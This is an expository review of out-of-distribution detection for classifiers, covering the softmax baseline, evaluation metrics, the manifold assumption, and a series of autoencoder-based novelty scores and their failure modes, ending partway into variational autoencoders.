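# Detecting distribution shift and estimating classifier confidence with learned summaries of the training data

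## Why a classifier needs a record of its training data

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike the data it learned from. It matters most for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because they assign one of those classes to every input. A network that learned to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, and may give that label a high probability.

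A distribution describes how often each possible input occurs. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. One way to tell the two apart is to fit a second, compact model to the training data and check each new input against that model instead of the data itself. This second model is a summary of the training data, and may be a small neural network, a boundary around the data, or a set of averages and spreads. Researchers have tested such summaries mainly on image classifiers.

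### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a classifier's training data and that of the inputs it receives in use. In a covariate shift, P(x), how often an input x occurs, changes, while P(y|x), the probability that x has the label y, stays the same. The classes are the same, but they look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. It also lists other ordinary causes: a camera that starts to blur, more fog than the designers planned for, and a car designed for US roads but imported to the UK.

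A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data, so the classifier cannot label inputs from those classes correctly. Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the definition of a label changes but the distribution of inputs, P(x), does not. A summary of the inputs therefore cannot reveal a concept shift.

Benchmarks usually reserve "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for new classes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) counts covariate-shifted images, such as a blurry photo of a dog, as in-distribution (ID) because the classifier should be able to handle them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also counts them as ID. But the blurry photo does come from a different distribution, so a detector that flags it is correct under the plain definition of OOD, even though the benchmark counts a false alarm.

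Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. They could not sort OOD datasets by meaning in this way for ImageNet-1K because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly by definition.

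### What a classifier computes

An image classifier passes its input through many layers of artificial neurons. The activations in the last layer before the output form a list of numbers, the feature vector z. The classifier also holds one list of weights w for each class, and multiplying the two gives a score for class k called a logit, ℓₖ = wₖ·z. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

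p(y = k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest value.

Softmax divides a fixed total among the known classes and leaves nothing for "none of these". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of a cactus and outputs 0.15 and 0.85. With two classes, the output depends only on the difference between the logits. A difference of about 1.73 produces 0.85 whether the logits are 10 and 8.27 or 1.73 and 0, so strong evidence for both classes can give the same result as almost no evidence for either. Dietterich (2021) explains in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* that a classifier models P(y|x), whereas detecting an anomaly requires P(x), or P(x|y) for each class.

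Confidence can also rise as inputs move further from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes at a constant rate. For almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights, the gap between the largest logit and the rest then keeps growing, so its softmax probability approaches 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative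 Neural Networks* (2023) removes the effect by adding an extra class that outweighs the original ones far from the data.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image therefore can't be scaled up without limit. The theorem only gives a reason to suspect that image classifiers have the same problem.

### The softmax baseline

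The standard baseline in this field uses no summary of the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging inputs whose largest softmax probability is low. They knew this probability couldn't be taken at face value, because a classifier of handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when fed random noise. The method can still detect such inputs because it relies only on how they rank, and real digits tended to get even higher probabilities.

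A novelty score, such as one minus the largest softmax probability, is meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score orders inputs. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so random scores give 50% on average. Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD inputs score 4, 6 and 7. The OOD input scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%.

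The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but anyone running a detector has to pick one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If a threshold accepts 19 of 20 ID inputs and 3 of 10 OOD inputs, the FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. Zhang and colleagues use the same name for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

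On these measures the baseline did well in 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 90% for digits against noise, despite the 91% confidence, and 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes. Their weakest result was an AUROC of 61%, for a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* that had to separate newspaper text from weblog text. The baseline is still widely used. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC at 85.23% for far-OOD images and 76.02% for near-OOD ones. They also tested many newer post-hoc detectors, which leave the trained classifier's weights unchanged. The best of these reached 78.17% on the near-OOD images, about two points higher than the baseline.

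*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains that softmax confidence can help detect unfamiliar images because the later layers of a deep network learn to respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image seldom contains those features in the usual combinations, so its activations are weak or oddly mixed and often fall near a boundary between classes, where softmax confidence is low. The paper also tested a digit classifier on about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, and the patterns that received the highest confidence had visible traces of digits.

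The same account explains the failures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an OOD input is detected only if it lies closer to a boundary between classes than 95% of the training data does, however unusual its location is otherwise. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on each of five image datasets in turn, using the other four as OOD data. A score based on the softmax output averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. They then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the feature vectors of the training images and scored each input by how improbable its features were, which raised the average to 92.6%. The network was the same in both cases, so the 4.2-point gain came from keeping a record of where the training data lay. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to OOD images whose feature vectors overlap with those of ID images, though some of the shortfall could reflect an imperfect fit of the bell curves.

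Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are much more critical in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Softmax measures uncertainty about which known label is right, and they argue that this differs from uncertainty about whether any known label applies. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so classifiers are rightly unsure about them. Scores based on the logits separated these ID photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Confident mistakes were also common, and such scores had an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 ImageNet models. Much of the difference from the milder conclusion of Pearce and colleagues comes from the test data. They paired datasets with little in common, such as digits and clothing, while Li and colleagues included unseen classes that look much like the known ones.

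Dietterich reports an experiment that shows where a network loses evidence of novelty. The network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the other four served as novel classes. Scoring images by their largest logit gave an AUROC of 0.776 for detecting the novel classes. A second classifier, given the same feature vectors and labelled examples of the novel classes, reached 0.905. When the network itself had learned all ten classes, the AUROC was 0.987. So the feature vectors contain evidence of novelty that the logits lack, and the images contain further evidence that the feature vectors lack. A summary can be built from the images or the feature vectors, but one built from feature vectors cannot recover what the network has discarded.

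### The manifold assumption

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static. The manifold assumption is that real images lie on or near a curved surface, called the training data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

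*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial but repeats two observations that support it. First, slightly changing the contrast or brightness of a natural image produces another natural image, so each has close neighbours. Second, pixels chosen at random almost never form a meaningful picture. A well-known set of 698 images of a sculpted face illustrates the hypothesis. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but only three things vary: two camera angles and the direction of the light.

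The number of dimensions in a real dataset is less certain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to the sculpted face and got estimates from 3.5 to 25.7. For handwritten images of the digit 1, where the expected value is between 8 and 11, the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 for ImageNet. A detector only needs the number of dimensions to be small compared with the number of pixels, and even the highest of these estimates is. The data probably lie on several separate surfaces rather than a single sheet, since *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that the estimated dimension differs from class to class.

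An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. It can lie off the surface, as static does, or it can lie on a continuation of the surface where there were no training examples, as an unseen breed of dog might. A summary that measures only the distance to the surface will miss the second kind of input.

### From a summary to an alarm

Nearly all the methods fit a summary to the training data, use it to compute a novelty score S(x) for each new input, and flag the input when S(x) exceeds a threshold λ. They differ in the summary they use, and Dietterich groups them by what they compute: an estimate of the probability density, a boundary that encloses most of the data, the distance to known examples, or the error in reconstructing the input. Hodge and colleagues make a more practical distinction, between detectors that use the classifier's own features and detectors that are separate models. A detector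 that uses the classifier's features takes little computation to run, but its performance depends on the classifier's. A separate model scores inputs independently of the classifier, but it is a second system to build and check.

The threshold λ comes from held-out ID inputs that were not used to fit the summary, because a summary tends to overfit its training inputs and give them unusually low scores. With 1,000 held-out images and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, λ is the 950th score from lowest to highest. Barring ties, exactly 50 images score above it. If λ is 3.2, a new image that scores 3.5 raises an alarm and one that scores 2.9 passes.

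The 5% false-alarm rate is an estimate. With 1,000 scores, the actual rate on future ID images will probably fall between 3.6% and 6.4%; with only 100 scores, the range would be roughly 1% to 9%. When OOD inputs are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and the detector catches 80 of them. At a 5% rate, it will also flag about 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so only about one alarm in seven will be correct.

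This procedure does not control how many OOD inputs are accepted as ID. As Dietterich points out, that would require the distribution of scores for novel inputs, which is normally unknown. Li and colleagues object to summaries in general on the same grounds. In their simplest example, each input is one number, ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. Ranking by the number itself, from left to right, would give 92%, but only someone who already knew that the OOD inputs lay to the right would choose to do so. Better knowledge of the training data does not close that gap, which is a real limit on the method, though a modest one in this example.

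### Three questions for one score

People use novelty scores to answer three easily confused questions: whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the stream of inputs has changed, and whether a prediction is correct. The recipe above addresses the first. A stream can change without containing any unfamiliar inputs, for instance when a known disease becomes twice as common among a hospital's scans, so detecting such changes requires testing groups of inputs. Familiarity also doesn't determine whether a prediction is correct. A classifier may mislabel a handwritten figure halfway between a 1 and a 7 even if the figure is typical of the training data, and it may label the blurry dog correctly even though the image is unfamiliar.

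Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems and scored them separately. Dietterich lists four reasons why a classifier may be unable to judge an input: its features are ambiguous, the labels in its region are noisy, few training examples lie near it, or its class is new. A novelty score can respond to sparse data and new classes, but an ambiguous input in a region with many training examples will get a low novelty score.

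## Autoencoders: scoring an input by how badly it is reconstructed

An autoencoder is a neural network that copies its input to its output through a narrow middle. The first half, the encoder, turns an input x into a short list of numbers called the latent code, z. The second half, the decoder, turns z back into a full-sized copy, x̂. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (Agarwala, Dees and Lowman, 2022) describes a typical design for handwritten digits. The encoder's layers shrink from 784 numbers, one per pixel, to 128, 64, 32 and finally a latent code of between 2 and 19 numbers. The decoder's layers grow through the same sizes in reverse.

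Training needs no labels. It adjusts the weights of both halves to minimise the average squared distance between the n training inputs and their copies:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ||xᵢ − x̂ᵢ||²

The same distance, computed for one new input, is its reconstruction error, S(x) = ||x − x̂||², which serves as the novelty score. Most 784-pixel images can't be compressed into a handful of numbers. The network can reconstruct digits well only by exploiting what they have in common, such as a few connected strokes on a black background, so it should reconstruct images without those regularities badly. In terms of the manifold assumption, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface with no more dimensions than the code has numbers. Training pulls that surface towards the data, and the reconstruction error reflects how far an input lies from the surface. If the code were as long as the input, the network could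 copy every input unchanged, which would make every score zero.

The loss contains only training inputs, however. It rewards good copies of familiar inputs and does nothing to prevent good copies of unfamiliar ones.

### The linear case

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older method that also compresses and reconstructs each input. It finds the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface closest to the data and replaces each input with the nearest point on that surface. Suppose the data have a mean of zero, and the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface. The code is z = xV and the copy is x̂ = xVVᵀ. An autoencoder with no non-linear units learns the same surface if training reaches the optimum. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) builds on this result, which dates from 1989.

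A small example shows how the score works and how it fails. Let the training data be points (a, a) with a between 0 and 1, and let the code be a single number. PCA finds the diagonal line through these points. In effect, the code is the average of the two coordinates, and the decoder writes that average twice. The input (3, 1) has an average of 2, so its copy is (2, 2) and its squared error is (3 − 2)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. Training inputs have an error of 0, so (3, 1) correctly stands out. But the input (100, 100) is copied exactly, so its error is also 0, even though it lies about 140 units from the nearest training example, compared with 2 units for (3, 1).

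Bouman and Heskes prove that every PCA model and every fully trained linear autoencoder has this defect. Any point on the flat surface has the form a = cVᵀ for some list of numbers c. Because the directions in V are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, which changes nothing it multiplies. The copy of a is therefore

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

and the error is zero whatever c is. Since c has no upper limit, one can start at the outermost training example, as projected onto the surface, and move outwards until the distance to every training example exceeds any chosen value. A linear autoencoder may stretch or rotate the code by some invertible matrix C, but its decoder then undoes this with C⁻¹ and the same calculation goes through.

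The proof assumes that the training set contains no anomalies, so cleaner data would not prevent the failure. The proof does not show how often the failure matters. A flat surface with few dimensions fills a tiny part of a space with hundreds, so an unrelated input is unlikely to land exactly on it by chance, but an attacker who knows V could construct one that does.

### Non-linear networks

Most autoencoders contain ReLU units, which let the surface bend. For the diagonal data, a ReLU autoencoder could compute the code max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2) and use it for both output coordinates. It would reconstruct (−100, −100) as (0, 0), a very large error, but still copy (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes prove that this failure occurs for diagonal data of this kind and conjecture that it is common elsewhere. They reason, much as Hein and colleagues do about classifiers, that beyond the edge of the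 data no further ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one.

To see where errors vanish in practice, they trained small networks on two-dimensional data: one bell-shaped cluster, two clusters, and a noisy parabola, with 100 points per cluster or curve. The layers had 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, but they also trained a larger network on the parabola, with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units. They counted reconstruction as near-perfect if the mean squared error was below 0.1. With ReLU units and a single cluster, the network reconstructed a region well outside the data near-perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area the data occupied. On the parabola, both the small and large networks had even larger regions like this. With two clusters, the network also accurately reconstructed points in the empty space between them.

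Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better. Around a single cluster, the low-error region ended roughly where the data ended. But with two clusters, a strip of low error ran between them, and many training points had higher errors than points on the strip. Deep networks with sigmoid units are also hard to train, because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers.

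Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST. The encoder and decoder each had two convolutional layers, with ReLU units and a sigmoid at the output, and the code consisted of two numbers. They decoded points across the plane of possible codes, fed each resulting image back in and measured the reconstruction error. The code (−4.2, −5.2) produced an image with some digit-like strokes that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

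These images were found by a search, and a decoder's own output is about the easiest thing for an autoencoder to copy, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary inputs go undetected. One suspicious low-error region contained only a slanted 1, which is a valid digit. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and in some runs they vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next, so they are hard to rule out by testing. Bouman and Heskes recommend running the same kind of search on any autoencoder before relying on it, using gradient descent when the code is too long to scan.

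### Simple images get low scores

Autoencoders also fail on ordinary datasets, without any search for inputs that fool them. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the remaining digit as OOD data. The AUROC averaged 67.7% over the ten choices. It fell to 13.1% when the missing digit was 1, so the unseen 1s usually had lower reconstruction errors than the nine digits used for training, because a network that can reconstruct the strokes of a 4 or a 7 can also reconstruct a single vertical line.

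The same thing happens with photographs. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 17.5% against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 0.6% against images of uniform grey. Against random noise, its AUROC was 100%. Reconstruction error depends partly on how familiar an image is and partly on how much detail it has, and a plain grey image has almost no detail to reconstruct. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because noise would then count as familiar.

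### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a clean input from a copy with random noise added. Because of this, its reconstruction error is related to probability density, unlike that of a plain autoencoder. Yoon and colleagues credit this result to Alain and Bengio (2014).

Let x̃ be a clean input x plus bell-curve noise of variance σ². Many clean inputs could have produced the same x̃, and the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, E[x | x̃]. Let p_σ be the density of the noisy data, which is the density of the clean data blurred by the noise. Differentiating p_σ and dividing by p_σ gives

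∇ log p_σ(x̃) = (E[x | x̃] − x̃) / σ²

The left-hand side is the gradient of the log-density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. So a well-trained denoising autoencoder moves each input slightly towards more typical data, by σ² times the gradient. When there is little noise, p_σ is close to the density of the clean data. For example, if the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01, the best output for the input 2 is 2/1.01, or about 1.98. Dividing the shift of −0.0198 by 0.01 gives −1.98, close to the gradient of the clean data's log-density, which is −2. Diffusion models rely on the same relation.

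The size of the shift measures how steep the density is, not how high it is. For two equal clusters of width 1, centred on −3 and 3, the density halfway between them is only about 2% of its value at either centre. But the two slopes cancel there, so the gradient is zero and the autoencoder returns the input unchanged. The formula also describes a perfect network, whereas training covers only the neighbourhood of the data, so the loss doesn't determine the output at a distant point such as (100, 100).

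In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, denoising raised the average AUROC for a missing digit from 67.7% to 73.1%. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 17.5% with or without denoising.

### Adding distance in the latent space

The input (100, 100) has a perfect copy, but its code is nothing like the training codes. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, proposed an early repair that uses this. They added the Mahalanobis distance of the code, which is its distance from the mean training code in units of the codes' own spread:

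S(x) = α · D(z) + β · (reconstruction error)

They set α and β so that both parts varied equally on held-out ID inputs. In the diagonal example, the training codes run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The code 100 is about 345 standard deviations from the mean, while no training code is more than 1.8 away.

Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit and used the other nine digits as OOD data. For each digit they chose the code length that worked best for reconstruction error alone, which favours the baseline. The combined score still lowered the FPR95 for eight of the ten digits. The FPR95 fell from 99.8% to 62.5% for the digit 8 and from 50.6% to 26.3% for the digit 9, but it rose from 27.2% to 65.6% for the digit 5. The network trained on 5s had a code of only two numbers, and other digits may have received codes close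 to those of the 5s.

The repair also made the code length easier to choose. With the digit 0 and a code of 64 numbers, FPR95 was 28.1% for reconstruction error alone and 2.0% for the combined score. With a code of 798 numbers, slightly more than the number of pixels in the image, the combined score was worse, at 72.6% compared with 50.0% for reconstruction error alone.

Agarwala and colleagues later found some support for examining codes. They fed images of random pixels to autoencoders trained on MNIST, and when the codes were short, the outputs often looked like digits. The digits that appeared depended on the random starting weights. An analysis of how the networks stretched the space around each code suggested that many of the random images had codes far from those of real digits. Reconstruction error would catch these images anyway, because an output that looks like a digit doesn't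 match an input of random pixels.

A single mean and spread suit a single class, and Denouden and colleagues tested only that case. With several classes, the mean can fall in the gap between them, where an unfamiliar input would look typical. Bouman and Heskes constructed a blend of 0 and 1 whose code lay on the border between the two classes, and they doubt that distances in the latent space are a reliable remedy.

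### Stronger compression

Shortening an autoencoder's code may not stop it from copying too much. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) tested this in particle physics on jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce, using eight measurements for each jet. The training set held simulated jets from events with top quarks, and the OOD inputs were hypothetical jets that partly consist of dark matter. A plain autoencoder with a code of six numbers had an AUROC close to 50%, which is chance level, and codes of five, four, three and two numbers did no better. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell back to chance as the autoencoder got better at reconstructing the training data.

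Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used compression for a more specific purpose, which was to squeeze the ID codes into a small, known region so that it is easier to tell whether a new code lies among them. Training fixes the decoder's behaviour only in that region, so an input's reconstruction error is informative only if its code lies there. Zhou therefore scored an input by multiplying the estimated probability that its code lies in the region by the probability that an ID input would have an even larger error.

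A code this small cannot hold the details of a photograph, so Zhou reconstructed the classifier's feature vector v instead of the image. The encoder was a single layer followed by a softmax, trained with the ordinary classification loss, so the code was a list of class probabilities. Zhou treated a code as familiar if its largest probability was high, a test close to the softmax baseline. One decoder rebuilt the logits from the probabilities, and another rebuilt the feature vector from the logits, so that neither had to recover all the lost information.

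Feature vectors brought a new difficulty. Classifiers tend to respond weakly to unfamiliar images, and a short vector has a small error even when its copy is poor. Zhou divided the error by the length of the original vector:

d(v, v̂) = ||v − v̂|| / ||v||

If we divide the reconstruction error by the input vector's length, a vector of length 10 with an error of 1 scores 0.1, and a vector of length 1 with an error of 0.5 scores 0.5. The second vector now scores higher, even though its error is smaller.

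Zhou measured the effect of each change with CIFAR-100 as ID data and cropped TinyImageNet images as OOD data. An earlier autoencoder that reconstructed images had an FPR95 of 42.0%. Reconstructing feature vectors instead, with the ordinary distance, raised it to 99.5%, and dividing by length cut it to 5.9%. The new encoder and its compression lowered it to 3.0%. The complete method reached 1.5%, with an AUROC of 99.4%. The paper's headline FPR95 of 0.2% comes from a variant whose AUROC was only 91.3%.

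Most of the improvement thus came from the choice of target and distance, and fairly little from the compression. The results also depended on the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and resized photographs of scenes as OOD data, the FPR95 was 0.5% for a Wide-ResNet and 14.6% for a DenseNet. Zhou had switched off weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, to make the classifiers more confident. This lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%. The 2022 comparison did not include the hard case of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

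### Comparing features instead of pixels

*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) still uses an autoencoder to reconstruct images, but measures the error in the classifier's features instead of in pixels. A slightly blurred copy can differ from the original in thousands of pixels while hardly changing those features. *READ* passes both the image and its reconstruction through the classifier and takes the Mahalanobis distance between the two feature vectors. It then adds this distance to the distance from the image's feature vector to the nearest class mean.

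The new error was still lower for simple images. Jiang and colleagues sorted OOD images into easy, medium and hard groups, whose content was simpler than, similar to or richer than that of the training data. Despite its name, the hard group was the only one the autoencoder detected well. To correct this, they estimated each image's complexity from how much a standard lossless method could compress it, and halved the reconstruction part of the score for every image whose complexity was typical of the training data. Unusually simple or detailed images kept their full error and so stood out more.

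With CIFAR-10 as ID data and nine OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 28.5%, against 38.3% for the best competing method. The competing methods date from 2016 to 2020, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but the breakdown of the score is still useful. Before the correction for complexity and a further step that slightly alters the input, the average FPR95 was 46.3% for the distance to the nearest class, 55.3% for the reconstruction error, and 37.6% for their sum, so the autoencoder contributed something that the classifier's features lacked. It contributed little in a second version with a retrained classifier, where the class distance had an FPR95 of 13.7% alone and 12.4% with the reconstruction error added.

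The averages obscure a failure on near-OOD images. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, the version without retraining had an FPR95 of 76.5%, compared with 62.9% for the plain softmax baseline. The correction cannot help here because it makes the same adjustment for an unfamiliar image of ordinary complexity as for a familiar one.

### Normalized autoencoders

All of these repairs leave the training loss without any penalty for copying unfamiliar inputs. The normalized autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues adds one by turning the reconstruction error into a probability density:

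p(x) = exp(−S(x)/T) / Ω

Here T is a constant called the temperature, and Ω is the total of exp(−S(x)/T) over all possible inputs. A low error now means a high density. Dividing by Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the model can't give every input a high density.

The plain solution to the diagonal example breaks this rule. Its error is zero along an infinitely long line, so Ω is infinite and no density exists. Yoon and colleagues show that a normalized linear autoencoder describes a bell curve, and that under certain conditions the best fit has the same spread as the data. Its reconstruction error is then proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Suppose the diagonal data also scatter slightly to either side of the line, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and T matches that scatter. The best normalized autoencoder then moves every copy about 2.4% of the way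 back along the line towards the mean. This barely affects training inputs, whose average squared error is about 0.0002. But it moves the copy of (100, 100) by about 3.4 units, for a squared error of about 12. The input (3, 1) still scores about 2, so (100, 100) now correctly gets the higher score.

For larger networks, nobody can compute Ω directly, but training needs only its gradient. Each training step lowers the reconstruction error on real examples and raises it on samples drawn from the model's own density. An unfamiliar input that the network reconstructs well has a high density, so it should eventually appear among the samples, and training will then make its reconstruction worse.

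The method depends on finding those samples. The standard procedure, Langevin sampling, repeatedly takes a small step towards lower reconstruction error and adds random noise. If it starts at training examples, it never reaches distant regions that the network also reconstructs well. Yoon and colleagues first ran it in the space of latent codes, decoded the result, and continued from that image in pixel space. This helps because images that the network reconstructs well tend to lie near the set of images the decoder can produce. The average AUROC for detecting an MNIST digit left out of training was 95.5% with their procedure and about 68% with two standard starting methods, which did no better than a plain autoencoder.

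The table gives their AUROC figures, in per cent, for autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10. The three networks had the same architecture.

| OOD images | Plain | Denoising | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.6 | 0.1 | 96.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 17.5 | 17.5 | 92.0 |
| Clothing | 65.0 | 67.1 | 81.9 |
| Faces | 65.5 | 66.9 | 88.7 |
| Random noise | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These figures are from 2021, and all five kinds of image clearly differ from CIFAR-10. They still show that the preference for simple images comes from the training loss rather than from reconstruction error itself.

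Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, tested whether the score follows the density. They trained a normalized autoencoder on 500,000 points from two bell-shaped clusters in two dimensions, where the true density is known. The learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979 over a grid that extended well beyond the clusters. The fit was good near the cluster centres and worsened further out.

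They then tested 1,600-pixel images of jets. Top quarks produce jets with three dense cores, while the more common jets from lighter quarks and gluons usually have one. A plain autoencoder trained on the common jets detected top jets with an AUROC of 89.5%, but one trained on top jets detected the common jets with an AUROC of only 39.1%. Normalization raised the second figure to 80.7% and barely changed the first, which became 90.4%. However, when the threshold was set to catch just 20% of top jets, the normalized autoencoder raised more false alarms. It wrongly flagged about one common jet in 75, compared with about one in 107 for the plain autoencoder.

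The link with density was also weaker for jet images. Das and colleagues compared the scores of two normalized autoencoders, one for each kind of jet, with the output of a classifier trained on labelled examples of both, and found a correlation of 0.851. Training was much less stable than in two dimensions, and learning T during training often gave scores on the wrong scale. They instead set T by hand to make the scores agree with the classifier. This requires examples of the novel inputs, which a novelty detector is supposed to work without.

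### The Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration examined why normalized autoencoders are hard to train. The usual loss is the average error on training examples minus the average error on the model's samples. Once the first average could not fall further, training kept lowering the loss by raising the second, and after about 275 passes through the data both grew out of control. A modified loss that is smallest when the two averages are equal prevented this. But after about 4,000 passes, detection began to get worse while the averages stayed equal, so the decline did not show in the loss.

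Equal average reconstruction errors don't guarantee that the samples resemble the data. Suppose the training inputs are the numbers 0 and 1, the model's samples are 0 and 5, and the network copies all of them equally well. The average errors are then equal, although 5 is far from both training inputs. The Wasserstein distance detects this. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Here 0 stays put and 5 moves 4 units to reach 1, so the distance is the average of 0 and 4, or 2.

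In the CMS experiments, this distance rose just as detection began to deteriorate, so the team could use it to decide when to stop training without any examples of anomalies. The collaboration then used the distance as the loss. The resulting Wasserstein normalized autoencoder trained stably, and its AUROC peaked where the distance was smallest. It matched or beat the earlier normalized autoencoders on the dark-matter jets that the plain autoencoder could not detect, and repeated training runs changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. It also worked when every hidden layer was wider than the input, because controlling the density made a bottleneck unnecessary.

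Computing the distance takes about 90% of the time for each batch, which makes training up to ten times slower. Scoring a new input takes no more computation than with a plain autoencoder. The number of dimensions is a greater obstacle for images. The distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving it could therefore take 2⁸ = 256 times as many points with the eight measurements per jet, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many with the 784 pixels of a small digit. The CMS Collaboration suggests avoiding this growth by replacing the exact distance with an average over one-dimensional projections, but all its results come from the eight-measurement jets.

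## Variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and diffusion models

Variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and diffusion models also define a probability density, but they build it from parts that are already normalized, which avoids the normalized autoencoder's total Ω. The density a model assigns to an input is that input's likelihood, and the obvious novelty score is S(x) = −log p(x). If the model matches the training distribution, unfamiliar inputs should have low likelihoods.

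Researchers usually report this score in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so a difference of one bit per dimension makes one image 2³⁰⁷² times as likely as another.

### Variational autoencoders

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a bell curve of possible codes, q(z|x), instead of a single code. Training draws a code from this curve, and the decoder turns it into a probability for every possible value of every pixel. The model also has a prior p(z), a distribution for codes in general, which is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An image's likelihood is an average over all possible codes. That average is impractical to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

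log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

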